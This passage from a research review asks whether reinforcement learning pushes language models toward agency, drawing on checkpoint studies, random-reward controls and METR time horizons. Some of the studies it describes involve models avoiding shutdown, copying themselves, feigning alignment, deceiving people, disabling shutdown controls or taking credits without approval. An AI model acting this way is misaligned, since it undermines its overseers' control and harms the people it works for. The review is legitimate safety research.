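Critics object that "incoherence" is too strong a name for the share of a model's error that comes from variance. A model with a variance of 0.001 and almost no bias would score over 99%, although it would hardly ever make a serious mistake, while a broken model that gave the same answer to everything would score 0. Variation also doesn't always mean that a system has lost track of its goal, since a perfect player of rock-paper-scissors has to vary its moves.

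They also question the link with length. Harder tasks lead to more slips, but there is no obvious reason for models to pursue a wrong goal consistently more often, so we would expect variance to make up a growing share of error. Comparing attempts at the same question doesn't fully remove the problem. For many questions, a short argument can plausibly support only one or two answers while a long one can support several, so the result might reflect the questions rather than the models.

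Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who worked on the study, replied that developers try hard to reduce total error but put little pressure on the balance between bias and variance. The study is about what the remaining failures look like, and he expects measured trends to predict this better than thought experiments. He agreed that a broken model could score as perfectly coherent. He also called the effect of size complex and the effect of length extremely robust. Hägele and colleagues revised their online summary and now report an "inconsistent relationship" between intelligence and error-incoherence.

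Sohl-Dickstein's reply convincingly defends the measurement, but error-incoherence doesn't measure agency, because it leaves out everything a model does right. An agent that completed 99 out of 100 long projects by careful planning, and failed the last one in an unpredictable way, could score close to 1. The study is useful evidence against the idea that larger models will automatically fail in more consistent ways, but it can't show whether they plan more when they succeed.

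### Why choices and errors can move apart

A model can have more consistent preferences and still make more variable errors, because the tests measure different things. In a preference test, the model makes one short choice, and the researchers average over many repetitions. On a long task, each step depends on the ones before it. A model that gets 99% of individual steps right will complete 100 steps without an error only 37% of the time, and the errors will come in different places on different attempts.

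Greater reliability could produce both trends. Suppose a larger model follows its ranking in 99% of choices instead of 90%, and passes a difficult software test 80% of the time instead of 20%. Its rate of preference cycles falls from 9% to 1%, while its error-incoherence on that test rises from 0.2 to 0.8. We would therefore be wrong to call the model simply more coherent or less coherent.

### What a size comparison leaves open

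Larger models can do more, which makes it hard to tell whether training pushed them harder toward agency. A small model might be unable to keep track of eight possible faults in a machine, so it could not learn to plan a repair, however strongly the reward favored planning. A larger model given the same reward might learn easily and end up more agentic, even though the training pressure was the same.

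Suppose researchers have an agency test that gives the scores below.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| After further training, if training adds nothing | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| After further training, if training pushes | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The finished models differ by 0.3 in both cases, so a comparison of finished models would look the same whether or not further training had any effect. Mazeika and colleagues tested chat models that had all been through further training, so their trend has this limitation. To measure the effect of further training, researchers would need to test the base models as well. They would also need runs with random rewards to show whether the rewards caused any rise.

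Developers also often give larger models more computing power and training text, so size alone may not explain the differences between small and large models. Comparisons across companies add differences in data and methods. The newest studies of preferences include models as recent as GPT-5.4 and Gemma 4, but none includes the strongest models of late 2026.

Developers typically train each model size in a family separately, so a large model usually isn't descended from a small one. Comparing them is more like comparing living species of different sizes than following a fossil lineage. Comparing an ancestor with its descendants requires checkpoints from a single model, whose size stays fixed as training continues.

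## Reinforcement learning followed checkpoint by checkpoint

A developer who saves checkpoints can test earlier versions of a model directly, whereas biologists usually have to estimate what an ancestor was like from its descendants. Researchers can give a model the same test before reinforcement learning, at several points during it and at the end, and count how often a later checkpoint scores higher than an earlier one. The model's size, design and pre-training stay the same throughout, so they can't explain a change in the scores.

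The checkpoints of one training run still show only one path that training could take. Each checkpoint inherits the chance effects of earlier updates, and neighboring comparisons share measurement errors. If one checkpoint scores too high by luck, the test will show a rise just before it and a fall just after it. Another run from the same starting point could end very differently, as Mao and colleagues found with random rewards. Ten runs with two checkpoints each would therefore be better evidence about training in general than one run with a hundred checkpoints.

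### A rise and fall in Olmo 3

*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* follows instrumental behavior through the training of the Olmo 3 reasoning model with 7 billion weights. The researchers tested 16 checkpoints: one after supervised fine-tuning, one after preference training and 14 from RLVR. Each checkpoint answered the same 76 questions about situations that might tempt a model to avoid shutdown, hack computers, copy itself, hide unwanted behavior, pretend to be aligned with human wishes, or deceive people. In one question, the model is organizing a climate conference that influential skeptics plan to attend, and must explain how it would handle them, including any steps people might not notice.

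GPT-4o scored every answer from 0 to 1, and answers scoring 0.5 or more counted as instrumental. The last two columns below compare each checkpoint's answers with those of the fine-tuned model of the same size.

| Checkpoint | Instrumental answers | 95% confidence interval | Newly instrumental | No longer instrumental |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, after fine-tuning | 25.0% | 15.8–35.5% | | |
| 7B, after preference training | 38.2% | 27.6–48.7% | 18 | 8 |
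| 7B, RLVR step 200 | 46.1% | 34.2–57.9% | 22 | 6 |
| 7B, RLVR step 350 | 36.8% | 26.3–47.4% | 17 | 8 |
| 7B, RLVR step 800 | 22.4% | 13.2–31.6% | 10 | 12 |
| 7B, end of RLVR | 11.8% | 5.3–19.7% | 3 | 13 |
| 32B, after fine-tuning | 35.5% | 25.0–46.1% | | |
| 32B, end of RLVR | 22.4% | 13.2–32.9% | 7 | 17 |

The researchers describe the rate as rising during preference training and early RLVR, then falling, but most of the rise came before RLVR began. The first eight RLVR checkpoints, up to step 350, average 38.3%, almost exactly the rate after preference training. The peak at step 200 is only six answers above that rate, and the checkpoints on either side scored 34.2% and 38.2%. With one answer per question, a difference of six answers could easily be noise, so the study gives little reason to think that RLVR itself raised the rate.

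The later fall is clearer. The rate of instrumental answers declined at every checkpoint from step 275 onward, and the final model gave 9, down from 19 after fine-tuning. Of the 16 answers that changed category between those two checkpoints, 13 changed from instrumental to non-instrumental. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 2% of the time.

The paper reports two sets of p-values (the probability of seeing a difference at least this large by chance) for this comparison. The abstract gives 0.015 for one test and 0.03 for the other, while the main text gives 0.009 and 0.02. All four come from tests that check only for a decrease, although the study's question was whether RLVR makes instrumental behavior more likely. Testing for a change in either direction would roughly double them, to between 0.018 and 0.06. The evidence for a decrease in this run is therefore moderate,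 whichever set is correct.

From the end of preference training onward, the rate fell between checkpoints 11 times, rose twice and stayed level once. These pairs of checkpoints all come from one run, so they aren't independent. The same split among 13 independent ancestor-descendant pairs would be good evidence of a shared tendency to fall. The 32B model adds a second lineage, and its rate also fell, but the researchers tested only its two endpoints and would have missed any rise in between. Both models come from the same developer, who used largely the same training data for each.

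### The second judge

To check GPT-4o's scores, the researchers had Gemini 2.0 Flash score the same answers. The two judges agreed on an average of 68.75% of answers, ranging from 55.3% at step 200 to 88.2% at the end of training. The researchers suggest that the final model's answers were easier to classify consistently.

The figures suggest instead that Gemini scored all or nearly all answers as not instrumental. If it had scored every answer that way, the two judges would have agreed only on the answers that GPT-4o also scored as not instrumental, which were 75.0% after fine-tuning, 53.9% at step 200 and 88.2% at the end. The reported agreement rates are 75.0%, 55.3% and 88.2%, and at most other checkpoints the match is exact or within one answer. The average gap between the judges' scores after fine-tuning, 0.303, also equals GPT-4o's average score, as it would if Gemini had scored everything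 at zero.

So Gemini probably found almost no instrumental behavior at any checkpoint, or returned no usable scores. In either case, agreement rose at the end only because GPT-4o flagged fewer answers. Gemini's results therefore neither confirm nor contradict the fall in instrumental behavior, and the whole trajectory depends on GPT-4o's judgment. Having people score a sample of answers would help more than adding a third model.

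### Answers cut short

The researchers allowed each answer at most 1,024 tokens, which are short fragments of text. Ettinger and colleagues allowed up to 32,768 during reinforcement learning, and their reasoning models used more than 10,000 on average. Many of the test answers probably ended partway through the model's reasoning, before it chose what to do.

Longer responses could have contributed to the late fall. Ettinger and colleagues report that responses became slightly shorter early in reinforcement learning and then slowly lengthened. If an instrumental passage is equally likely to appear anywhere in a response, growth from 1,500 to 3,000 tokens would reduce the share of such passages within the first 1,024 tokens from 68% to 34%, even if the model's reasoning were no less instrumental.

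But the limit is unlikely to explain the whole fall. Under the same assumption, responses would have to become about three times as long to lower the rate from 38% to 12%, but Ettinger and colleagues describe only a slow increase. The fine-tuned model wrote long responses too, so the limit must have cut off some of its answers. A later model might still begin its responses differently, for example by restating the question at length. Rerunning the test with the limit used in training would show how much this matters.

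### What the fall might mean

The researchers suggest that RLVR gives a model little reason to seek resources or avoid shutdown, because it rewards correct answers to narrow problems. They also suggest that limits on how far a model can move from its starting behavior may hold these tendencies back. The first suggestion fits the training better. Ettinger and colleagues removed the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, so that penalty can't have caused the fall.

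About a fifth of the training prompts were general chat, and the rewards for those came from another language model's scores rather than from checking answers. That model may have given cooperative answers higher scores, so the fall could come from the chat rewards rather than from mathematics and code. Training one copy without the chat prompts would test this.

During the same run, the model's rewards rose steadily in every subject, so in this lineage optimization improved performance on the training tasks while instrumental answers became less common. That counts against the idea that better performance always brings more instrumental behavior. It is much weaker evidence about agency, because the model could have become better at planning while becoming less inclined to avoid shutdown. The test also records what a model writes about an imagined situation, which may differ from what a finished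 agent does with real tools.

### Creating abilities or bringing them out

Reinforcement learning can make a model more agentic by creating abilities the model lacked or by bringing out abilities it already had but rarely used. If it only brings out existing abilities, any push toward agency should weaken once the model uses them reliably, and pre-training would limit how agentic the model could become.

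Researchers try to distinguish these possibilities with pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose a base model solves one problem on 10% of attempts and another on 2%. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first on 90% of attempts and never solves the second.

| Attempts allowed | Base model, average of both problems | After reinforcement learning |
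|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 45% |
| 10 | 42% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 50% |

The trained model is much better with one attempt, but the base model can solve more of the problems if it has enough attempts.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version. As one training run progressed, pass@1 rose while pass@256 fell. A checkpoint study that measured only pass@1 would have shown steady improvement and missed the decline in the range of problems the model could solve.

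Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' success. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems the models had solved on a test of school mathematics. The base model had solved 25 of them and reasoned correctly at least once on 24. The trained model had also solved 25, with correct reasoning on 23.

Training on a stronger model's solutions did extend the range of problems a model could solve. This fits SWE-Master, where most of the gain came from imitating stronger models. Preference training may do the same, since Ettinger and colleagues found that it raised Olmo 3's pass@k on competition mathematics, even with 32 attempts. A rise during post-training therefore does not necessarily come from reinforcement learning, as the jump in instrumental answers during preference training also suggests.

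### How short training can mislead

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, examined the internal activity of a small Qwen model at 13 checkpoints. They trained a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activity into features that people can often interpret, such as "a new step of reasoning begins." They used the same autoencoder for every checkpoint so that each feature kept the same meaning throughout the run.

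Reinforcement learning mostly strengthened features for arithmetic symbols, paragraph breaks and the layout of mathematical text. About 86% of this strengthening happened in the first 50 steps. Adding the strengthened features directly to the base model's activity raised its rate of correct answers in the required format from 5.0% to 19.2%, compared with 17.5% for the trained model. Accuracy changed much less when answers were scored regardless of format, so most of the early gain came from presenting answers in a way the automatic check could read.

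The same thing could happen in a test of agency. If the test accepts commands only in a certain format, a model that learns the format will seem to have learned to act. Researchers should therefore score the format separately, especially at early checkpoints.

When Du and colleagues trained a model for another 2,000 steps past an apparent plateau, its accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, even when they ignored the format of its answers. They also examined 29 problems that a related model, limited to its single most likely answer, solved only after reinforcement learning. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, but 23.5% of its individual attempts succeeded, so it could already solve these problems fairly often. We therefore can't tell from them whether longer training can teach a model to solve problems that the base model almost never gets right.

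### Training over many turns

The difference between creating an ability and bringing one out is less clear on long tasks. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the task about once in a million attempts, so 1,024 attempts give it only about a 0.1% chance of a single success. If training raises the success rate at each step to 95%, the model will complete the task 36% of the time. In practice, the model can now do something it couldn't do before, although training has only made familiar actions more reliable.

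*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a model that could search for information. The researchers trained two versions of the model on the same 200 problems, one by reinforcement learning and the other by imitating expert solutions. They then gave the base model and both trained versions 64 attempts at each test question. Some questions needed two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality.

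| Type of problem (100 of each) | Base model | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no searching | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Two searches in sequence | 77 | 73 | 81 |

On the sequential questions, the model solved five problems after reinforcement learning that it hadn't solved before, and failed one that it had. Zhai and colleagues interpret this as new ability, and the gap widened as they allowed more attempts, the opposite of what Yue and colleagues found. But a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 22% of the time. Failing 64 times also doesn't prove that a model can't solve a problem, since a model that succeeds on 1% of attempts has a 53% chance of failing all 64.

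The difference between reinforcement learning and imitation is stronger evidence. The model trained by reinforcement learning solved nine sequential questions that the imitating model missed, and missed only one that the imitating model solved. Imitation also narrowed the model's behavior. In 64 attempts at a question, the imitating model tried about 15 different series of searches, compared with 40 for the base model and 46 for the model trained by reinforcement learning.

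Reinforcement learning didn't teach the model to plan longer searches. Both the trained model and the base model gained little from more than two rounds of searching. Zhai and colleagues conclude that training made the model use the more successful of its existing strategies more often. *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models (2026)* is more skeptical of RLVR in general, describing the limits of base models as "largely unbreached." One reason it gives is that models learn from their own attempts, so a model that never tries a strategy can't earn a reward for it.

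*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports clearer gains from training models on four kinds of interactive task, including programming and database queries. The trained models stayed ahead of the base models as the number of attempts grew. Their advantage shrank when each attempt allowed fewer turns, and on some tasks it reversed.

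They then put a base model and its trained version in identical situations and compared their next actions. For programming, they scored each action by how many tests the code passed. For FrozenLake, a game about crossing a grid safely, they could calculate the exact value of every move, assuming perfect play afterward.

| Comparison | Programming | FrozenLake |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model chose the better action, all situations | 46.8% | 42.8% |
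| Trained model chose the better action, just after an error | 67.3% | 65.7% |
| Base model finished the task after an error | 22.9% | 38.6% |
| Trained model finished the task after an error | 38.5% | 51.3% |

Training made the models better at recovering from mistakes, but not at choosing actions in general. Across checkpoints from the programming run, the reward for whole attempts rose by 0.331 while the average quality of individual steps fell by 0.097.

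This is some of the most relevant evidence about agency, because recovering from a setback is part of steering toward an outcome. But a better planner should also choose better moves in FrozenLake, where the calculated values take future moves into account, and the trained model chose slightly worse ones. Training seems to have increased persistence more than foresight, perhaps because mistakes do less harm when the model can repair them.

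When Zhu and colleagues varied the number of turns allowed during training, performance improved at both short and long turn limits, and the quality of individual steps declined less. By changing the setup for reinforcement learning, developers can therefore change which parts of agency it strengthens.

Zhu and colleagues also compared how probable complete attempts were under each model. The trained model's individual actions were nearly as likely under the base model as the base model's own, but small differences in reasoning and actions added up over a whole successful attempt. The trained model gave such an attempt a probability about *e*<sup>228</sup> times as high as the base model did. This ratio exaggerates the practical difference because it applies to the exact wording, and many other wordings would work equally well. Still, a long attempt can be extremely improbable for a base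 model even when no single step is.

### Random rewards as a neutral control

None of these comparisons shows what would have happened without selection. Random-reward training is the nearest thing language models have to Polyworld's unselected runs.

In *Checking the Checkers*, the Qwen mathematics model gained 29.1 points with correct rewards and 21.4 with random rewards. If we treat the random-reward run as a control, only 7.7 points of the first gain depended on rewarding correct answers. A researcher without that control would have credited all 29.1 points to selection. Random rewards added little or did harm in the Llama and OLMo 2 models, so the same subtraction would leave most of their gain from correct rewards.

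*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) follows up on the contamination explanation and examines how random rewards lead Qwen models to fall back on memorized answers. As an example of the clipping explanation, if an update can raise a word's probability by at most a fifth, a word with a probability of 50% can gain 10 percentage points, while one with a probability of 1% can gain only 0.2.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, use mathematics and experiments to argue that clipping can't explain the gains by itself. Clipping makes a model's answers less varied, which doesn't necessarily make them better. They also found gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, so the effect isn't limited to the Qwen mathematics models suspected of contamination. They propose that random rewards do less damage to accurate models, which write fewer wrong answers for the rewards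 to reinforce by chance.

Mao and colleagues tested this by training two OLMo 2 checkpoints on identical responses with identical random rewards. The later checkpoint gained more regardless of which one had written the responses. When trained on the earlier checkpoint's responses, it gained 4.5 points on average and rose from 13.5% to 80% in its best run. The earlier checkpoint gained 0.6 points from the same responses and never finished above 9.5%. Both had received the same number of wrong answers rewarded by chance, so the difference must come from the models themselves.

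The prompt also matters. Mao and colleagues replaced the mathematics questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a problem step by step. After training on these prompts with random rewards, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. When they removed the instruction as well, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23% in every run. They suggest that the instruction draws out useful behavior, which random updates can sometimes strengthen.

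The rewards carry no information about the right answers. To prove this, Mao and colleagues imagine two runs with the same random draws but different answer keys. Neither run uses its key, so every response, reward and update is the same in both. Any improvement must come from the starting model, the prompts and the way the training procedure responds to the random draws.

### Why this control is imperfect

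A random reward doesn't select for correct answers, but the training procedure can still push a model in a particular direction. Chen and colleagues found that clipping tends to make a model more consistent. For example, if training squared the odds of a model's most common behavior, a model that plans in 60% of its attempts would rise to 69%, and one that plans in 40% would drop to 31%. The procedure would strengthen any majority habit in the same way, but researchers might take the first result for a drive toward agency.

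The runs can also differ in the amount of training. When a fair coin decides the rewards and attempts come in groups of eight, more than 99% of groups contain both rewarded and unrewarded attempts, so nearly every group changes the weights. With real rewards, a model that always solves half the problems and never solves the other half gets no updates. Its average success rate is also 50%, so matching the coin to that average would not make the runs comparable. Auerbach and Bongard's first control had a similar fault, because their unselected creatures went through more rounds of mutation.

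A closer control would check the attempts as usual and then shuffle the rewards among attempts at the same problem. Each group of attempts would keep the same number of rewards, and groups in which all attempts succeeded or all failed would still have no effect. The shuffled rewards would still act on the model's own habits, and clipping would still favor some of those habits, so this control wouldn't be perfectly neutral either.

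Researchers could also weaken selection gradually. *Checking the Checkers* describes how mistakes by the automatic check reduce the useful signal to a fraction

$$J = 1-\rho^+-\rho^-$$

where ρ<sup>+</sup> is the share of wrong answers that the check accepts and ρ<sup>−</sup> is the share of right answers that it rejects. A perfect check has *J* = 1, and a fair coin has *J* = 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. If selection causes a rise in agency, the rise should slow as *J* falls toward 0.

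The final scores may hardly change until *J* is very low. In one experiment that the survey covers, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, which corresponds to a *J* of 0.2. A Qwen model's score on a mathematics test still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when every reward was correct. Someone who compared only the final checkpoints would conclude that reward quality barely mattered. Comparing how fast the scores rose would be more informative, as it was in Polyworld.

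The starting checkpoint also affects the random-reward control. Near the end of OLMo 2's pre-training, correct rewards added an average of 79.5 points and random rewards only 4.3. For arithmetic, random rewards were close to neutral at that stage, but a little later they also produced large gains. Researchers who use random rewards as a control should therefore look for a stage at which correct rewards work well and random ones do little, and confirm that this holds for the trait they intend to measure.

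These experiments have mostly tested mathematics, with some programming and simple questions about invented facts. No published experiment appears to have measured planning or instrumental behavior in a language model trained on random rewards. Arithmetic scores are a poor substitute because a model can raise them just by finishing its answers in the right format.

Olmo 3 would be a good model to start with. Ettinger and colleagues repeated its 7B reinforcement learning run on improved infrastructure and reached similar performance in six days instead of fifteen. Researchers could start several runs from the preference-trained checkpoint, half with real rewards and half with shuffled ones, and score all of them on the 76 instrumental questions and a separate test of planning. If instrumental answers became just as rare with shuffled rewards as with real ones, rewarding good answers did not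 cause the fall.

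## Trends among released AI systems

Checkpoints show what happened within one lineage, but a claim about AI systems in general needs evidence from many. Released models are the closest thing we have to a record of those lineages, though outsiders can rarely study the versions that developers rejected. We could still test whether the least agentic models are more agentic than they used to be, whether scores are skewed within model families, and whether fine-tuned models are usually more agentic than the models they were built from. But all three tests are hard to apply because most of the published data on long tasks covers only the strongest models.

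### How to measure a time horizon

The best-known trend among released models is in their time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. The main source for this measure is METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that the nonprofit updates as it tests new systems. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its results. In its simplest form, the curve is

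$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^b}$$

Here *t* is how long the task takes a human, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *b* is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 2 hours and *b* is 0.6, the model should complete 80% of 12-minute tasks, 50% of 2-hour tasks and 20% of 20-hour tasks.

A 2-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people. METR explains that agents usually finish several times faster, partly because they can often write a program in one go and need to look up less. A model might therefore complete a long task through knowledge, with little planning. But METR's typical multi-hour task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem, and METR doesn't count a set of separate problems as one long task.

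METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, attributes the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. Adapting to mistakes is part of steering toward an outcome, so time horizons provide some evidence about agency, but they mostly measure capability. METR chooses the scaffolding for each model after trying it on a small set of tasks, so some of the growth may come from better software around the models.

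### Faster growth at the top

The original paper found that the longest time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By August 2025 the pace had increased. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) now puts it at about 3.6 months (110 days) and reports time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. At that rate the horizon grows tenfold in a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the original rate.

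The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, and counting failed human attempts would raise them by 28% to 47%.

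Estimates of long time horizons are especially uncertain. When METR expanded its tasks in January 2026, it had timed humans on only 5 of the 31 tasks estimated to take at least eight hours (METR, 2026). *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In November, METR added harder tasks meant for models at this level.

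Growth may also be slower outside tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared data on work inside OpenAI and Google with horizons estimated from the models' general capability scores. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The gap widened between June and October. The estimates are extrapolations rather than METR's own measurements, but the gap is a good reason not to assume that agents handle messy work as well as well-specified tasks.

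### What the best models can show

Poleg's *The Task Horizon* labels a chart of METR's data as the running maximum of 26 models. A running maximum can't fall, because a weaker new model leaves the old record in place. It rises even in a passive trend. In the worked example with even odds, the highest of 26 lineages would reach about 22 on average after 100 steps and about 45 after 400. With 1,000 lineages, it would be above 30 after 100 steps, so releasing more models also tends to raise the record.

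The speed of the rise is more informative. In the passive example, the maximum grows roughly with the square root of time, so it takes four times as long to get twice as far. Similarly, if each new model's time horizon were equally likely to be the previous one multiplied or divided by some typical factor, the record would take longer and longer to double. The doubling time has instead become shorter, which is hard to explain by random steps of a constant size.

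Agency could also have risen quickly because models changed more at each step. Developers have spent more on training, and a bigger training run could change a model's agency more in either direction. Developers also copy whatever worked in the leading models, so lineages don't change independently of one another. The speed of the rise therefore counts against the simplest passive trend, but it doesn't show that most lineages tend to gain agency or that training causes the gain.

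### The low end is hard to see

If training pushes AI systems toward agency, the least agentic models should become more agentic too. METR's data can't show whether they have. In 2025 its update log included several open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download: DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2 Thinking. Between December 2025 and May 2026, METR added eight new models, none of them open-weight. A chart of these results would show the lowest scores rising even if small models had stayed the same, because METR had stopped adding them.

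METR warns readers not to treat its results as a complete record. Its staff have limited time and tend to choose models that matter for the risks of autonomous AI. Open-weight models take extra work, because METR needs a company that can run them reliably without keeping its private tasks. METR also didn't retest any models from before 2023 on its January 2026 tasks, so their horizons come from an older set of tasks.

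The best open-weight models are improving. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long they took to match earlier scores by the leading proprietary models. In early December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed those models by 93 days and Amazon Ergo by 177. If the same delays applied to time horizons that double every 110 days, the leading models' horizons would be about 1.8 times as long as Kimi K3.1 Pro's and 3 times as long as Amazon Ergo's.

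But the best open-weight model is still the maximum of its group, and its score would rise in a passive trend too. To test the minimum, researchers would need scores for ordinary small, cheap models from successive years, compared at equal general capability.

Even with those scores, equal growth in time horizon might not mean equal improvement. Fithian (2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*) reanalyzed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Increasing a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If small models made the first increase while large ones made the second, a standard chart would show them improving at the same rate.

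Choosing one test for every year is also difficult. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that comparing all historical models on a single set of benchmarks is a mistake, because each benchmark belongs to a particular era. Every small model might score zero on a test hard enough for the best models of 2026.

The result also depends on which systems count. If every kind of AI model counts, the low end of the range hasn't disappeared. In 2025 the most downloaded model on Hugging Face, the largest public repository of AI models, was a program that detects explicit images and has almost no agency. This resembles Miconi's point that bacteria still outnumber everything else, and it rules out a driven trend across all AI models. There could still be one among language models that developers train to act.

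### Family trees on Hugging Face

Comparing models with the models derived from them would be a stronger test, and open-weight models make it possible. Many developers who upload a model to Hugging Face record which model they started from. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) used these records to build family trees from 1.86 million models.

Researchers have found that two models fine-tuned from the same parent usually resemble each other more than either resembles the parent, which suggests that the changes have a shared direction. Suppose a parent has 100 traits and each child differs from it in 10. If the changes are random, the two siblings will usually have about one change in common, so they will differ from each other in about 18 traits, more than either differs from the parent. If eight of the changes are the same, the siblings will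 differ from each other in only 4.

However, the traits in the study were mostly labels and documentation that developers had uploaded with the models:

| Trait | Main change from parent to child |
|---|---|
| License | From restrictive or commercial to more permissive |
| Languages supported | From many languages to fewer, especially English |
| Type of task | From extracting features, through generating text, to classification and reinforcement learning |
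| Documentation | About half as long, and more often generated automatically |

These changes went mostly in one direction. For example, 23% of child models had a different task label from their parent, and 95% of those changes followed a single order. But Laufer and colleagues didn't test how the models behaved or examine their weights. The label "text generation" can apply to both a simple chatbot and a software agent, so their results can't show whether agency rose, fell or stayed the same.

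Some of the shared direction may come from limits on how far a trait can change, or from how people fill in the labels. A base model that supports many languages has more languages to lose than to gain, much as a lineage at its lower bound can only rise. Siblings may also look alike because the same software generated their documentation. About 30% of derived models have documentation marked as automatically generated.

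Model family trees would still be useful for testing agency. Researchers could give parent models and their fine-tuned versions the same tasks, with the same scaffolding, and count how often the fine-tuned version scored higher. They would need to exclude versions that had only been compressed. In IBM's Granite 3.1 family, for instance, only 5 of the base model's 18 direct descendants were fine-tuned, and the other 13 were only compressed.

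Counting models would exaggerate the amount of evidence. A parent model with 500 children has 124,750 pairs of siblings, but they all share one ancestor. Different sizes of the same model may also appear as separate families. Laufer and colleagues treat the versions of Qwen1.5 with 0.5 billion and 1.8 billion weights as unrelated, although the same developer made both. The proprietary models with the longest time horizons don't appear in these family trees.

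### Selection by developers and buyers

Even if released children were usually more agentic than their parents, training need not be what pushed them upward. Suppose a developer trains ten versions of a model, and training is equally likely to raise or lower each version's agency. The changes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. If the developer releases only the most agentic version and builds the next ten from it, agency will rise by about 1.5 points per generation, or 7.7 points over five. The released version will be more agentic than its parent 99.9% of the time:

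$$1-\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{10} = 0.999$$

An outsider would see a driven trend among the released models, even though the average version was no more agentic than its parent. This kind of selection would also make the record rise steadily, whereas it slows down in the passive example.

Developers have a strong commercial reason to select for agency. Cloutier and colleagues credit coding and agent tasks with raising the annualized revenue of Anthropic, the developer of Claude, to more than $65 billion as of August 2026. They consider the open-weight models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the same tasks. Several developers are therefore competing for the same customers, and we would expect their models to become more agentic even if their training methods had no general bias toward agency.

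Revenue shows what buyers pay for, but not how developers respond. Developers might choose more agentic checkpoints, train on more agent tasks, or improve the scaffolding. Buyers may also care only about finished work and its price, in which case agency would spread because it helps finish the work. Demand also varies across types of AI. The model with the most recorded descendants on Hugging Face was FLUX.1-dev, which generates images.

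Training aimed at agent tasks can raise scores on them, as SWE-Master showed. Released models suggest that the choice of tasks matters too. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarizes a report by *MIT Technology Review* on METR's November results. Reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but is harder to apply where success is unclear or slow to confirm. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff judged none of the results useful.

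That is what we would expect if training strengthens whatever developers can reward. But tasks that need judgment may also be harder for other reasons, and Kinniment and colleagues found that models were also improving on tasks that are hard to score. ryan_greenblatt points out that progress in 2025 had no very large jumps, even though developers used much more reinforcement learning. This is evidence against a sudden effect of more reinforcement learning, but the doubling time did become shorter, so a gradual effect remains possible.

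Developers could separate these influences with data that they rarely publish. They could test every version from a round of training for agency, including the rejected ones. If the versions scored higher than their parent on average, training tended to increase agency, but if only the released version did, the increase came from the developer's choice of which version to release. To measure the effect of the tasks, the developer could train two copies of the same parent for equally long, one on agent tasks and the other on single questions, and compare them on new tasks.

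### Ability and inclination

A model that can complete long tasks may not be inclined to seek resources or avoid shutdown, even when doing so would help. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) measured this ability and this inclination separately. Ten models were given seven computer tasks, each with an official method and a tempting shortcut. In one task, an agent had to stop a cloud service from running out of credits. The agent could scale down services and request an extension, or take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. Other shortcuts involved disabling shutdown controls or using someone else's account.

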